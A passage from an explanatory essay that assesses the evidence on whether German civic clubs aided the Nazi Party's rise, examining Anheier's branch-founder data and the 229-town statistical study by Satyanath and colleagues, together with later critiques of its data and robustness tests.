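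Bosshart and colleagues do not treat these shares as typical of the party, because the writers chose to enter and tended to be early, committed members. The lack of life stories from people who stayed out of the party is a more serious problem for the question about clubs. Abel's accounts can show that some people reached the party through associations, but not that belonging to an association made anyone more likely to join.

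### The lone members who founded branches

Anheier's research allows a comparison that Abel's does not, because it includes people who failed to build up the party as well as people who succeeded. *Movement Development and Organizational Networks* (Anheier, 2001) studies the party's "single members", who lived in places with no local branch or district organisation. Party headquarters in Munich kept a register of them, with 652 entries from 1925 to 1930.

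These people never made up more than about 1 percent of the party, but Anheier estimates that they founded nearly a quarter of the 771 branches it added between the end of 1925 and the end of 1928. The estimate is rough because it includes many people whose files only suggest that they were founders, and because the party's figures leave out branches that closed or merged.

Anheier then searched the party's files for the other organisations these people had belonged to. The table includes only people explicitly named as founders in the files.

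| Other memberships on record | Single members | Share who founded a branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 2% |
| One | 81 | 12% |
| Two | 40 | 22% |
| Three | 23 | 13% |
| Four or more | 32 | 37% |

Single members with four or more memberships were about 18 times as likely to found a branch as those with none, and three times as likely as those with one. These ratios are based on very few people, since 37 percent of 32 is only about twelve founders.

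The files may also exaggerate the gap. About three-quarters of the single members had no other membership on record, and Anheier thinks the real number of memberships was very probably higher. A man who founded a branch is likely to have left a thicker file than one who only paid his dues, and a thicker file was more likely to mention his other groups.

The kind of group matters even more. Satyanath and colleagues cite the ratios as evidence about connections in civic society, but 350 of the 397 recorded memberships were in right-wing nationalist groups. These included the Freikorps, militias formed from disbanded army units; an antisemitic league that had more than 110,000 members before the authorities banned it in 1922; and the Stahlhelm, which had begun to exclude Jews by 1924. The other 47 were in bodies such as sports clubs, the Red Cross, the German Alpine Society and volunteer fire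 brigades.

Anheier concludes that the founders of party branches belonged to overlapping nationalist circles that were "largely secluded from the rest of German civil society". This is evidence against the view that the party's early organisers were isolated people. But it is weak evidence that choirs and chess clubs spread the party, and it fits Chambers and Kopstein's view that a group's effect depends on what it believes. Commitment to the nationalist cause could also explain much of the pattern, because a committed man would be likely both to join four nationalist groups and to found a branch.

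Good connections did not guarantee success. Alfred D., an architect, had fought in the Freikorps and taken part in Hitler's attempted coup of 1923. In 1926 he moved to Auerbach in north-eastern Bavaria to start a branch, but political opponents called for a boycott of his business and soon drove him away. He then moved to Lauf, another Bavarian town, and helped found a branch there in 1928.

### Were the clubs already weakening?

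Oded Heilbronner, a historian of the Black Forest region, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Berman's. Satyanath and colleagues summarise his view as being that the Nazis found their opening because civic society was growing weaker after 1930. Plausibly, members who had lost their jobs might have stopped paying their dues, and a club that no longer met could not keep people loyal to one another or help them refuse together. This would revive part of mass-society theory, with the Depression isolating people.

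Anheier and Heilbronner may both be right, but about different years. Most of the founders Anheier studied were active before 1929, when the party was small and needed people who could introduce it to others. Heilbronner's argument is about the years after the party's breakthrough, when nearly everyone had heard of it.

Attendance and dues records from the same clubs before and after 1930 could help settle whether Heilbronner or Berman is right. Heilbronner's account implies that the Nazi Party gained most where clubs had lost the most members, while Berman's implies that it gained most where clubs were still active.

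### The takeover after January 1933

Once Hitler was chancellor, the Nazis no longer had to win clubs over. Under a policy of *Gleichschaltung*, or "bringing into line", they broke up the socialist associations, put party members in charge of many others, and merged or closed more. Allen found that club life in Northeim withered because there was little point in meeting friends to talk if everyone had to watch what they said. Nationalist groups also lost their independence. The Stahlhelm became part of the stormtroopers in practice after 1933 and merged with them fully in 1935.

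Evidence from these years is easy to misread. A choir with a Nazi chairman in 1934 may have chosen him freely in 1930, accepted him under orders in 1933 or elected him in the hope of being left alone. Party membership roughly tripled between January 1933 and 1935, to nearly 2.5 million, so about two-thirds of the members in 1935 had joined after Hitler took office. Bosshart and colleagues find that the surge came only after the election of March 1933, when it was clear who had won. Studies of how clubs helped the party rise therefore have to exclude these later members.

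The takeover suggests that many clubs were still outside the party's control in January 1933, which fits Koshar's finding that most of Marburg's groups had no known Nazi member. Berman writes that the Nazis had captured a wide range of associations by then. This is true of the farmers' league but probably overstated for the average choir.

A dictatorship may seize a club because it fears what the members could do together, or because it wants the hall and the membership list, so the takeover does not prove that the clubs had been obstacles. It is more telling that the Nazis broke up the workers' associations but kept many middle-class clubs going under new leaders. They probably saw the workers' clubs as the greater danger, and workers had been less willing than the Protestant middle class to vote Nazi.

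The clubs' quick surrender does not prove that they could never have resisted. By the spring of 1933, a chairman who refused to cooperate faced both the police and the stormtroopers, and the parties that might have defended him were disappearing. Trade unions had helped defeat a coup in 1920 with a general strike, but they had the elected government on their side. A choir that gave in during May 1933 had no such ally, so its surrender is poor evidence of whether its members had spread the Nazi Party's message in 1928 or argued against it.

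## The study of 229 German towns

To find out whether the Nazi Party generally grew faster where there were more clubs, Satyanath and colleagues collected the same measurements for 229 towns, including Marburg and Northeim. Their study is the main statistical evidence that clubs helped the party, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how they counted clubs and recruits.

### Counting the clubs

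The researchers found the clubs in city directories, printed guides to useful local contacts such as doctors, bank branches and associations. Often the only surviving copy was in the town's own library or archive. Germany had 547 towns with more than 10,000 inhabitants in 1925. The researchers excluded 65 that are now in Poland or Russia. Of the rest, 170 did not reply to their enquiries and 115 had no directory from the 1920s. That left 197 towns, and the researchers also found directories for 32 smaller places. Where a town had several directories, they used the one closest to 1925.

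These directories listed 22,127 associations. Sports clubs made up 18 percent, choirs 15 percent and military associations, mostly for veterans, 13.5 percent. They also included 1,352 clubs for animal breeders, 163 chess clubs and 95 gentlemen's clubs.

The average town had 2.6 associations per 1,000 inhabitants, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. This average gives a small town as much weight as a city. Across the combined population of the 229 places, about 16 million, there were only 1.4 associations per 1,000 people, because big cities had fewer clubs for their size.

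The directories do not give the number of members, so a chess club with nine players counts as much as a gymnastics club with nine hundred. For 42 of the cities, Satyanath and colleagues could compare sports clubs per head with sports club membership. The correlation was 0.47, so the number of clubs accounted for only about 22 percent of the variation in membership. If errors like this are random, they make a real link look weaker than it is.

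### What the directories miss

The researchers left out political and religious groups. They wanted to study clubs that people had started themselves, and they thought of parish groups as the work of the church. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) point out in *Persistence and Historical Evidence* that the researchers apparently also left out professional and business groups, which made up about a third of the associations in the 1925 directory for Worms. The study therefore provides little evidence about organisations like the farmers' league that Darré took over, or the white-collar employees' association to which Emil Wissner belonged.

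Guinnane and Hoffman also object to the choice of towns, which leaves out Berlin and 11 of Germany's other largest cities. They found directories in German libraries for most of the missing places, including about 70 percent of the towns in the lost eastern territories, so the sample could have been much larger. The towns whose archives replied may also differ from the others.

The towns that Satyanath and colleagues studied differ little from German towns overall on the features they could check. They are larger, averaging about 72,000 inhabitants against 32,000 for all German towns above 5,000. But their shares of Catholics, Jews and blue-collar workers are similar, and the Nazis won 40.0 percent of the vote there in March 1933, against 41.6 percent in all towns. Guinnane and Hoffman answer that the towns could still differ in ways that nobody measured. A more definite limit is that the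 sample includes no villages, because the Nazis did particularly well in the countryside and in small towns.

The directories were also incomplete. One historian found that Tübingen's usually covered nearly two-thirds of the town's associations. The data include only 13 clubs for Essen, an industrial city of 630,000 people. At the sample's overall rate, Essen would have had nearly 900.

Gaps like Essen's could create a false link between clubs and Nazi recruitment. Guinnane and Hoffman suspect that the directories were especially likely to omit workers' clubs, whose members seldom joined the Nazis. An industrial city would then seem to have few clubs and would also have few Nazis, even if clubs had no effect on recruitment. The same could happen in a Catholic town whose social life took place in parish groups. The researchers hold the shares of workers and Catholics constant, which deals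 with much of this problem, but only if the number of missing clubs closely follows those shares. They also found a link of similar strength in the 70 mostly Catholic towns and in the other 157, so the contrast between Catholic and Protestant towns cannot fully explain it.

### Counting the recruits

The Nazi Party kept a card for each member, and 11.6 million cards survive, mostly for people who joined after Hitler took power. The political scientist Jürgen Falter and the sociologist William Brustein had a sample of 38,752 cards. Satyanath and colleagues matched the home towns on these cards to their directories and found 9,169 people who had joined between 1925 and January 1933. These were about 2 percent of the people who joined in those towns during that period.

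The average town has 40 cards, but big cities account for many of the cards. A town of 25,000 people would typically have about 16 for the whole eight years, or two a year. With numbers this small, chance can make support for the party look stronger or weaker than it was. This makes comparisons between towns less precise, but it should not favour towns with many clubs.

The sample also has far too many early members, because the people who drew it took every card from before 1930 in the boxes they had selected, but only a few from later years. To correct for this, Satyanath and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations each town was above or below the average in each year, then averaged each town's scores. A town that was one standard deviation above the average in 1926 and one below it in 1932 would average zero over those two years.

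This method gives each year equal weight, however many people joined, and this affects the results. The years from 1925 to 1928 supply about half of a town's score, although only about 7 percent of the people who joined before 1933 did so in those years.

### The main estimates

The simplest comparison splits the towns into two halves by association density. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 inhabitants joined the party in the half with more clubs, compared with about 28 in the other half, a difference of 27 percent.

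The ratio is more reliable than the two figures, which depend on the rough multiplier of fifty. Germany as a whole had about 14 Nazi Party members per 1,000 people in January 1933. The town figures are higher partly because they include people who joined and later left.

When the researchers used the full range of densities instead of two halves, they found a standardized effect of 0.20, which rose to 0.25 when they held constant a town's population, its share of Catholics and its share of blue-collar workers. Ignoring population hides part of the link because big cities had fewer clubs for their size but somewhat more recruits than otherwise similar towns. The effect of 0.25 is for a town with 4.2 associations per 1,000 people compared with one with 2.6.

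To account for other differences between towns that could matter, the researchers added controls for unemployment, welfare recipients, war veterans, tax payments, the Jewish share of the population, Hitler's speeches and votes for other parties in the 1920s. With these controls, the effect was slightly larger, at 0.28. It fell to 0.14 when they compared towns only with others in the same German state, and was then only marginally significant, meaning that chance could more easily have produced it.

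Satyanath and colleagues consider the comparison within states too strict because it excludes differences in club density that arose when some states made it easier than others to found clubs in the nineteenth century. But the states also differed in other ways, including how firmly they dealt with the Nazis, and a comparison across state borders could mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the clubs. The lower figure, from the comparison within states, is probably the safer estimate of the link's strength.

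Weighting each year equally also raises the estimate. In their online appendix, Satyanath and colleagues adjusted the figures so that recruitment followed the party's real growth, which gives most of the weight to the years of heavy recruitment after 1929. The standardized effect fell from 0.25 to 0.14. With all the controls and comparisons only within states, it was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.25 figure is an average over years, and the link was weaker for the typical recruit, who joined during the Depression.

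Guinnane and Hoffman tested how far the result depends on a few towns. In the online appendix to *Persistence and Historical Evidence* (2024), they removed the two towns with the largest residuals, where recruitment was furthest above the prediction. The estimate fell by a quarter but remained significant. Removing the 23 Bavarian towns nearly halved the estimate. They also estimated the link for the median town, a method that extreme cases hardly affect, and found little effect. Satyanath and colleagues had run a similar test with more controls and found a significant effect of 0.20, so the answer seems to depend on the choice of controls. Voigtländer and Voth dispute an earlier version of this criticism in *Response to Guinnane and Hoffman*.

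Two unusual towns change the estimate by a quarter, which should not happen if the link is equally strong in all 229. But those two towns are not necessarily errors in the data, and the link remains when they are excluded. There is fairly good evidence of a positive link, but its size is much less certain.

### What doubling the clubs would mean

Satyanath and colleagues also estimated the link in logarithms, using the total number of clubs and the total number of recruits in each town:

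ln(recruits) = 0.156 × ln(clubs) + the effects of population, religion and occupation + error

In an equation of this type, 1 percent more clubs goes with about 0.156 percent more recruits. The paper applies the same ratio to a doubling of clubs and reports 15.6 percent more recruits, but the ratio is accurate only for small changes. Twice as many clubs goes with 2 to the power 0.156, or about 1.114, times as many recruits, so the correct figure is about 11 percent.

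In the paper's example of an average city with 2,000 recruits, doubling the number of clubs would be associated with about 228 more recruits, whereas the paper gives 312. The coefficient is also quite uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the usual measure of how far chance could have moved an estimate, runs from about 3 to 21 percent more recruits for a doubling of clubs.

The slip does not affect the claim in the paper's abstract that one standard deviation more clubs goes with at least 15 percent more recruits. A standard deviation is 0.942 on the paper's logarithmic scale, or about 2.6 times as many clubs. Raising 2.6 to the power 0.156 gives about 1.16, or 16 percent more recruits. A town would have needed far more than twice as many clubs to gain the 15.6 percent that the paper attributes to a doubling.

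### Chess players, veterans and workers

The table gives the standardized effect of each kind of club on party recruitment. These results help test Putnam's expectation that bonding groups do most of the harm. They also help show whether the party simply did well in towns that already had many nationalist groups.

| Clubs counted | With basic controls | With all controls, within states |
|---|---|---|
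| All | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Civic | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Military | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Bridging | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Bonding | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The civic group contains hikers, musicians, chess players, animal breeders, women's associations and others without a military or nationalist purpose. The researchers excluded choirs, gymnasts and sports clubs because some had become more nationalist after the war. The effect was still nearly the same as for all clubs. Some apparently harmless clubs may still have been nationalist. Guinnane and Hoffman mention gardening clubs that invited nationalist speakers.

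Towns with many civic clubs also tended to have many veterans' associations, so an apparent effect of one could be due to the other. When Satyanath and colleagues included both in one calculation, the effect was 0.21 for civic clubs and 0.11 for military ones, and only the first was significant. The military effect disappeared when towns were compared within the same state.

This fills a gap in Anheier's evidence. Nearly all the recorded memberships of his branch founders were in nationalist groups, so it was unclear whether ordinary clubs had also helped the party. The town data suggest that they did, or at least that the party recruited well where such clubs were common. The two findings are compatible, because a branch's founder and its later members could have come from different social circles.

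Bridging clubs were also associated with faster recruitment, which counts against the idea that they protect democracy. The association was larger for bonding clubs, as Putnam would expect, but chance could explain the difference. When the researchers considered both kinds together and compared towns within states, the association was larger for bridging clubs (0.15) than for bonding clubs (0.03).

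The test of bonding is also narrower than it sounds, because nearly three-quarters of the groups in that category were military associations. The rest included lodges, student fraternities and gentlemen's clubs, so the result is better evidence about veterans than about exclusive clubs in general.

The bridging category has a different weakness. Satyanath and colleagues had no lists of members, so they sorted clubs by activity and counted every choir and sports club as bridging. Since workers and the middle class often had separate clubs, a town could have had a dozen "bridging" choirs, none of which included both. The results show that clubs of a usually open type did not hold the party back, but they leave open what effect clubs with truly mixed memberships had.

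The researchers identified workers' clubs by their names, such as the Workers' Cycling Club. These clubs had a standardized effect of only 0.07, not distinguishable from zero. All other clubs had an effect of 0.28 when analyzed together with workers' clubs. This pattern would be expected if a club spread the party's message only where members were open to it. But chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of club, and the count of workers' clubs is probably the least complete in the data.

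### Early and late recruits

The timing of recruitment fits the argument that clubs matter most while a movement is small. Satyanath and colleagues found a standardized effect of clubs of 0.26 for people who joined between 1925 and 1928, and 0.15 for those who joined from 1929 to January 1933. Chance would produce a gap about this large in roughly one case in five, so the difference is only suggestive. Within states, the early effect was 0.15, and the later one was too small to distinguish from zero.

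Clubs may have increased later recruitment partly by helping the party find early members, who then brought in others. Where the party recruited well before 1929, it tended to recruit well afterwards too, with a correlation of 0.51. When the researchers held early recruitment constant, the effect of clubs on later recruitment dropped to 0.10. They estimate that early recruitment accounted for about 40 percent of the link between clubs and later recruitment.

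The 40 percent figure depends on the assumption that no lasting feature of a town made it receptive to the Nazis in both periods. Some towns may have had such a feature, for example a popular nationalist newspaper. Early recruitment would then predict later recruitment even if the first members had persuaded nobody, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the newspaper's effect to those members.

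### The growth equation

So far the comparisons have been between one town and another. To see how the party grew within each town, Satyanath and colleagues used an equation for its yearly growth:

growth = β × ln(M) × A + γ × ln(M) + town effect + year effect + error

M is the number of party members in the town in the previous year, and A is the town's association density. Growth is the change in the logarithm of membership over the year. The town effect accounts for everything about a town that stays the same, such as its religion or a long nationalist tradition, and the year effect for whatever happened across the country, such as the start of the Depression.

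The coefficient γ (gamma) describes how growth changes as the local party gets bigger. It was −0.69 for 1929 to 1932, so larger branches grew more slowly in percentage terms. This is unsurprising, since ten members can double their number more easily than a thousand can.

The coefficient β (beta), which measures how clubs alter that slowdown, was 0.051 for the same years. In a town with 2.6 associations per 1,000 people, the combined coefficient on ln(M) was −0.69 + 0.051 × 2.6, or about −0.56. With 4.2 associations per 1,000, it was about −0.48. Growth still slowed as the branch got bigger, but less so in towns with more clubs.

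The researchers take this to mean that existing members recruited better where they had more clubs to recruit in. β was much larger for 1925 to 1928, at 0.61. The early and late growth gaps for the two imaginary towns come from these estimates.

This is stronger evidence than a plain comparison of towns, because a fixed trait that makes a town friendlier to the Nazis in every year cannot produce the result. Another trait could still produce it if it helped existing party members attract new ones faster and was more common in towns with many clubs. For example, people in such towns might have talked more with their neighbours. The researchers checked for part of this by letting the effect of existing members vary with religion, occupation, unemployment and their other controls, and β hardly changed.

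The data are sparse for such a demanding calculation. Towns with no members in the sample drop out because zero has no logarithm, and the early estimate uses only 404 yearly observations from the 229 towns. Also, if the sample by chance includes too many of a town's early members, the branch looks too big at first and its later growth too slow. This may explain part of the negative γ, although it is harder to see why it would make β positive.

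The researchers also had only one count of clubs for each town, so they could not observe what happened to the party when a town gained or lost clubs. Heilbronner's suggestion that clubs were weakening after 1930 therefore remains open.

### Votes for the Nazis and for their rivals

Nazi Party members canvassed, paid dues and talked to their friends, so towns with more members should have cast more votes for the party. Satyanath and colleagues had town-level results for three elections.

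| Election | Average Nazi vote in the towns | Extra vote with one standard deviation more clubs |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 3.4% | 0.88 points |
| September 1930 | 18.4% | 1.4 points |
| March 1933 | 40.0% | 1.4 points |

The difference fell from about a quarter of the party's average vote in 1928 to less than a twentieth by 1933. Clubs therefore cannot account for much of the party's rise from 3 percent of the vote to 40. They would have helped it survive and organise while it was small, so that it was ready when the Depression made voters look for an alternative.

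The link between clubs and Nazi votes is weaker when comparing towns within the same state. Figures in the online appendix of Satyanath and colleagues imply that one standard deviation more clubs was associated with a Nazi vote share about 0.35 percentage points higher in 1928. The estimates for 1930 and 1933 were around one point and no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also estimated that party membership accounted for 86 percent of the link between clubs and votes in 1928 and 46 percent in 1933. This fits the idea that clubs supplied members who then found voters, but it has the same weakness as the estimate for early and late recruits. A town where the Nazis were popular would have had both more members and more votes, regardless of who canvassed.

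Other radical parties do not show the same pattern. The Communists and the DNVP, the main conservative nationalist party, each won about 10 percent of the vote in 1928. The Communists did slightly worse in towns with more clubs, with standardized effects between −0.08 and −0.12 in the three elections. The effects for the DNVP were close to zero, between −0.01 and 0.04. Satyanath and colleagues conclude that the Nazis were uniquely successful at using clubs.

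The Communist result fits the formula in which clubs help a party only if its supporters are more common in clubs than in the town as a whole. Communist workers were probably rare in the middle-class clubs that make up most of the directories. The DNVP result is harder to explain, since the party's voters were the sort of people who joined those clubs. Perhaps members of an old, familiar party had little news to pass on. The result still counts against a simple version of the amplifier view, in which clubs help every party whose ideas their members already like.

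Votes are a poor substitute for membership, however, because a party can sign up many members through clubs without gaining votes, especially if a rival is winning over its supporters. The researchers wanted to compare membership in all the parties but could not find records for the other parties. They therefore could not fully rule out that people in some towns were simply keener to join organisations of any kind. Such people would have joined more choirs, chess clubs and political parties, including the Nazi Party.

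## Whether the clubs caused the party's growth

A town whose residents are keen to join organisations may have both more clubs and more party recruits. If researchers don't measure this keenness, it is an omitted variable, and it can make clubs appear to cause recruitment even when they don't, however many towns they study.

Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of the towns with many clubs had a popular nationalist newspaper, compared with 40 percent of the towns with few, and that each paper brought the party 10 extra recruits per 1,000 inhabitants. The towns with many clubs would then have had 2 more recruits per 1,000 (0.2 × 10), even if the clubs had no effect. The real gap between the two halves of the sample was about 7.5 per 1,000. To produce all of it, each newspaper would have had to bring in more than 37 recruits per 1,000, more than the party's whole intake in the average town.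 A single omitted variable would therefore need a very large effect to explain the entire link, but several weaker ones could explain it together.

### Comparing similar towns

With population, religion and occupation held constant, Satyanath and colleagues found that towns with more clubs had lower unemployment and smaller Jewish populations, among other differences. To see whether such differences mattered, they used all their control variables to predict how many Nazis each town should have had. Towns with more clubs did not have higher predictions once population, religion and occupation were held constant. The test gives reasonable confidence that the measured differences did not inflate the main estimate by more than about a fifth.

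The researchers also compared each town that had an above-median number of clubs with the most similar towns among those with fewer. When they matched towns on population alone, recruitment was about 0.45 standard deviations higher in the towns with more clubs. The gap fell to 0.26 when they also matched on religion, occupation and location. In the strictest version, they compared only towns of similar size in the same state, and the gap was 0.28, though chance alone would produce one that large nearly one time in ten.

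Matching is useful because it doesn't assume that each control has a straight-line effect. A city of 500,000 might differ from a town of 20,000 in ways that no single adjustment for population captures, and matching avoids comparing them. But like ordinary controls, it accounts only for measured differences. Two towns with the same size, religion and workforce could still have had very different newspapers.

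### Medieval pogroms as a sign of old hatred

Hostility to outsiders is one possible omitted variable, since people in a xenophobic town might have both formed close-knit clubs and supported the Nazis. Nobody surveyed attitudes to Jews in the 1920s, so Satyanath and colleagues used a proxy from the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, when people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and attacked them. Two of the researchers had argued in an earlier study that these towns remained more anti-Semitic than others six centuries later.

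The test covers only the 92 of the 229 towns that have a documented medieval Jewish community. Among these, towns with a medieval pogrom were about 22 percentage points more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s. They also gave the Nazis about 2 percentage points more of the vote in 1928, which is a lot for a party that averaged 3.4 percent. But they had almost the same number of clubs per 1,000 inhabitants as the towns without a pogrom, with a difference of about 0.1.

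The small sample makes that last figure imprecise. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 fewer clubs to 0.9 more, and 0.9 is over half a standard deviation. The test is good evidence against a very strong link between old anti-Semitism and club life, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

It also depends on medieval pogroms being a good guide to attitudes in the 1920s, which Guinnane and Hoffman doubt. In the earlier study, which they re-examined, 20 of 320 places had attacks on Jews in the 1920s, and 19 of those 20 had also had a medieval pogrom. But when they left out Bavaria, the estimated link shrank by about a third and became about a third less precise. Voigtländer and Voth dispute their criticisms. If the medieval record is a poor guide to modern attitudes, its lack of connection with clubs is weak evidence on whether anti-Semites had more of them.

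### Gymnasts and singers of the 1860s

The most ambitious defence uses an instrument, which is something that affects the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a king had tossed a coin in 1850 to decide which towns could have clubs, and the towns that were allowed them still had more clubs in the 1920s. The coin toss would have been unrelated to anything else that made a town more likely to support Hitler later. If the towns that were allowed clubs also had more Nazis, the clubs would be the likely reason.

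A good instrument must predict the number of clubs in the 1920s, which researchers can check. It must also have no link to Nazi recruitment except through those clubs. Researchers cannot check this directly, so they have to argue for it.

German history offers something slightly like random assignment of clubs to places. Before 1848 the German states restricted clubs heavily, outlawing gymnastics associations from 1820 and sending police to watch choirs. The revolution of 1848 failed, but the old restrictions never returned in full. How they ended varied from place to place, partly because local officials had different attitudes. Clubs that formed in this period tended to last, and many put their founding date in their name.

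Satyanath and colleagues built their instrument from two records, the membership of gymnastics clubs in 1863 and the number of singers each town sent to a national festival in Nuremberg in 1861. They divided both by the town's population. The records cover about 150 of the 229 towns, while the ordinary estimates in the table use nearly all of them. All the effects are standardized.

| Comparison | Ordinary estimate | Estimate with the instrument | Strength of the instrument (F) |
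|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.20 | 0.70 | 18.4 |
| Basic controls | 0.25 | 1.08 | 9.7 |
| All controls | 0.28 | 0.98 | 14.7 |
| All controls, within states | 0.14 | 0.73 | 5.7 |

The F-statistic measures how reliably the clubs of the 1860s predict those of the 1920s. It should be at least 10 by a common rule of thumb, or about 16 by a stricter standard. The instrument meets the rule of thumb in two of the four comparisons and nearly meets it in a third, but it is weak within states.

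The first three estimates are statistically significant, even by a test designed for weak instruments, but the estimate within states is not (p = 0.164). If clubs had no effect, chance would produce a link at least this strong about one time in six.

The estimates with the instrument are three to five times as large as the ordinary ones. The researchers attribute this to the directories, which count clubs rather than members and so make the ordinary estimates too small. That could explain a gap of this size. If the number of clubs accounts for only 22 percent of the variation in membership, as it did for sports clubs, and the rest is random error, the ordinary estimate would be about 22 percent of the true one, and a good instrument would give a figure about 4.5 times as large.

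A bad instrument could also make the estimate too large. The estimate is a ratio of two coefficients, given here before standardizing. With all controls, one more point on the index of 1860s clubs goes with 0.41 more clubs per 1,000 people in the 1920s and a Nazi recruitment score about 0.23 higher. Dividing 0.23 by 0.41 gives an effect of about 0.56 for each extra club per 1,000 people. If the gymnasts and singers of the 1860s had any influence on recruitment other than through the 1920s clubs, the calculation would divide that influence by 0.41 too, making it look more than twice as large.

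When towns are compared only within states, one point on the index goes with 0.26 more clubs and a recruitment score only about 0.11 higher. The link between old clubs and Nazi recruits is therefore less than half as strong as before. The final estimate obscures this drop, falling by only a quarter, because it is a ratio and both of its parts shrink. The instrument works partly because of differences between states, so the objection to comparing towns across state borders applies to it as well.

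If the gymnasts and singers of the 1860s were nationalists, their towns may have passed on nationalism as well as clubs. Satyanath and colleagues reply that these people mostly wanted a united Germany with a parliament and a bill of rights. Towns with more gymnasts and singers did not vote more for nationalist or xenophobic parties between 1890 and 1912. Where records survive, towns that had sent delegates to the left-wing Democratic Congresses of 1848 also had more clubs in the 1920s.

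This is fairly convincing about ideology, but sending a choir to Nuremberg could be linked to the party's growth in other ways. A town that could afford to send a large choir probably had a prosperous middle class, and it might still have had one in the 1920s. Distance could also matter, because singers who lived near Nuremberg had a shorter journey and the surrounding region of Franconia became an early Nazi stronghold. The gymnastics records do not have this problem. Comparing towns within the same state should reduce it, but the instrument is then too weak to settle the matter.

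The researchers estimated how badly the second condition would have to fail for the result to lose its statistical significance. More than two-thirds of the link between the old clubs and Nazi recruitment would have to run through something other than the clubs of the 1920s. That is reassuring, but the calculation does not apply to the comparison within states, which was not significant to begin with.

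### How strong an unmeasured factor would have to be

Researchers who cannot rule out omitted variables can at least ask how strong they would have to be to overturn a result. Economists often use a method that Emily Oster published in 2019. It compares the unmeasured factors with the measured ones through a ratio called delta (δ):

δ = (link between club density and the unmeasured factors) / (link between club density and the measured factors)

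Researchers calculate each link by combining the factors into one score, giving more weight to those that affect Nazi recruitment more, and then taking the slope of club density on that score. The measured factors here are the socioeconomic and political controls, such as unemployment and earlier votes for other parties. Researchers usually take a δ of 1 to mean that the unmeasured factors distort the comparison as much as the measured ones do. Many economists call a result robust if δ would have to be larger than 1 for the effect to be exactly zero.

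Satyanath and colleagues applied this test to all clubs, to civic clubs and to military clubs. In each case they reported only that the necessary δ was negative. They took this to mean that unmeasured factors, if anything, made the clubs' effect look smaller than it was.

Masten and Poirier (2026) found in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that the published figures were wrong. Satyanath and colleagues had apparently used a shortcut formula that holds only when δ is exactly 1 and some other conditions are met. The correct values are −32.0 for all clubs, 0.99 for civic clubs and 1.42 for military clubs. A negative value means unmeasured factors would have to be linked to club density in the opposite direction from the measured ones. By the usual standard, the result for all clubs still looks extremely robust, while the result for civic clubs falls just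 short.

Masten and Poirier also object to the standard itself because it considers only an effect of exactly zero. A negative effect would also contradict the study's conclusion, since it would mean that clubs slowed the party's growth. For all clubs, a negative effect becomes possible once δ reaches only 0.586.

An estimate can become negative more easily than it can reach zero, because some quantities change sign without passing through zero. The fraction 1/x, for example, is 1 when x is 1 and −1 when x is −1, but it is never 0. In Oster's method, the possible effects for a given δ are the solutions to a cubic equation, which has up to three. When δ is 0, the only solution is the ordinary estimate, 0.17 on the study's own scale. That solution gets larger as δ rises, but when δ reaches 0.586, a negative solution also appears. When δ is exactly 1, the two solutions are about 1.89 and −0.09,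 and we cannot tell from the data which is right.

The extra solutions appear because the method allows for an unmeasured factor that follows the number of clubs almost perfectly. Suppose nearly every town with many clubs had a nationalist newspaper and almost no other town did. It would be very hard to separate the newspapers' effect from the clubs'. The figures might fit equally well if the newspapers had won the party many members and the clubs had driven some away.

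The table shows how large δ would have to be before the effect of clubs could be negative, under different assumptions about how much of the variation in recruitment all the factors together could explain and how far the ordinary estimate could be from the truth.

| Clubs counted | All factors explain everything; error of any size | All factors explain 30% more than the measured ones; error of any size | All factors explain 30% more; error at most twice the estimate |
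|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.586 | 0.953 | 2.83 |
| Civic | 0.736 | 0.994 | 2.99 |
| Military | 0.899 | 0.993 | 3.06 |

The value of 0.586 comes from the harshest assumption, that a complete list of causes would explain every difference in recruitment between towns. This assumption cannot hold here because the study relies on a small sample of membership cards, so some of the variation between towns comes from which cards happened to be drawn. No newspaper or other omitted variable could explain that variation.

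The value of 2.83 requires more generous assumptions, including that the true effect lies between −0.17 and 0.51. The instrumental-variable estimate with the same controls was about 0.56, which is outside that range. Allowing an error of up to three times the ordinary estimate would include 0.56, but it lowers the value to 1.48. Under the harshest assumption about luck, even the tighter limit on the error raises the value only from 0.586 to 0.676.

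Much of the weakness comes from Oster's method rather than from this study. Masten and Poirier prove that the value at which the sign changes can never be above 1 unless researchers limit the possible error. Without such a limit, no study could pass the usual test. This matters well beyond research on the Nazis because 25 articles in five leading economics journals reported results from the method between 2019 and 2021.

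Still, the study does worse than most. Masten and Poirier recalculated 58 results from 31 earlier articles that had passed the old test under the harshest assumption. About three-quarters had a value of at least 0.94, so the study's 0.586 would be in the bottom quarter.

A δ of 1 is also less meaningful than it sounds, because δ would still be 1 if an unmeasured factor were ten times as strongly linked as the measured ones to both clubs and recruitment. The method assumes that unmeasured factors are unrelated to the measured ones, but an unmeasured factor such as a nationalist newspaper would surely have been related to votes for nationalist parties, which are among the controls.

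The results for civic clubs matter most for the debate about democracy, since few people would be surprised that veterans' leagues helped the Nazis. Satyanath and colleagues went too far when they wrote that the effect of civic clubs was never in doubt in this test, even allowing for chance in how the types of club rank. Military clubs have the highest value under two of the three sets of assumptions in the table, including the harshest, and nearly tie with civic clubs under the third. Masten and Poirier calculated no margins of error, so this ranking could be due to chance.

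### Repeating the study

Masten and Poirier reran the original study's calculations and obtained the same main estimates. Guinnane and Hoffman also worked from the original data and code. The main result is therefore not a calculation error. In their online appendix, Satyanath and colleagues left out the tenth of towns with the most clubs for their size, and the estimate rose from 0.160 to 0.193, so the result does not seem to depend on a few towns with unusually many clubs.

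But these checks all reuse the same towns. A stronger test would count clubs in places outside the sample, which now looks feasible using the directories that Guinnane and Hoffman located and the membership cards that Bosshart and colleagues digitised.

Spatial correlation between neighbouring towns is a different problem. If a rousing Nazi speaker toured ten towns in one valley, those towns would not provide ten independent pieces of evidence, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Studies that link modern events to the distant past are especially prone to this error, because places in the same region tend to have similar histories and politics.

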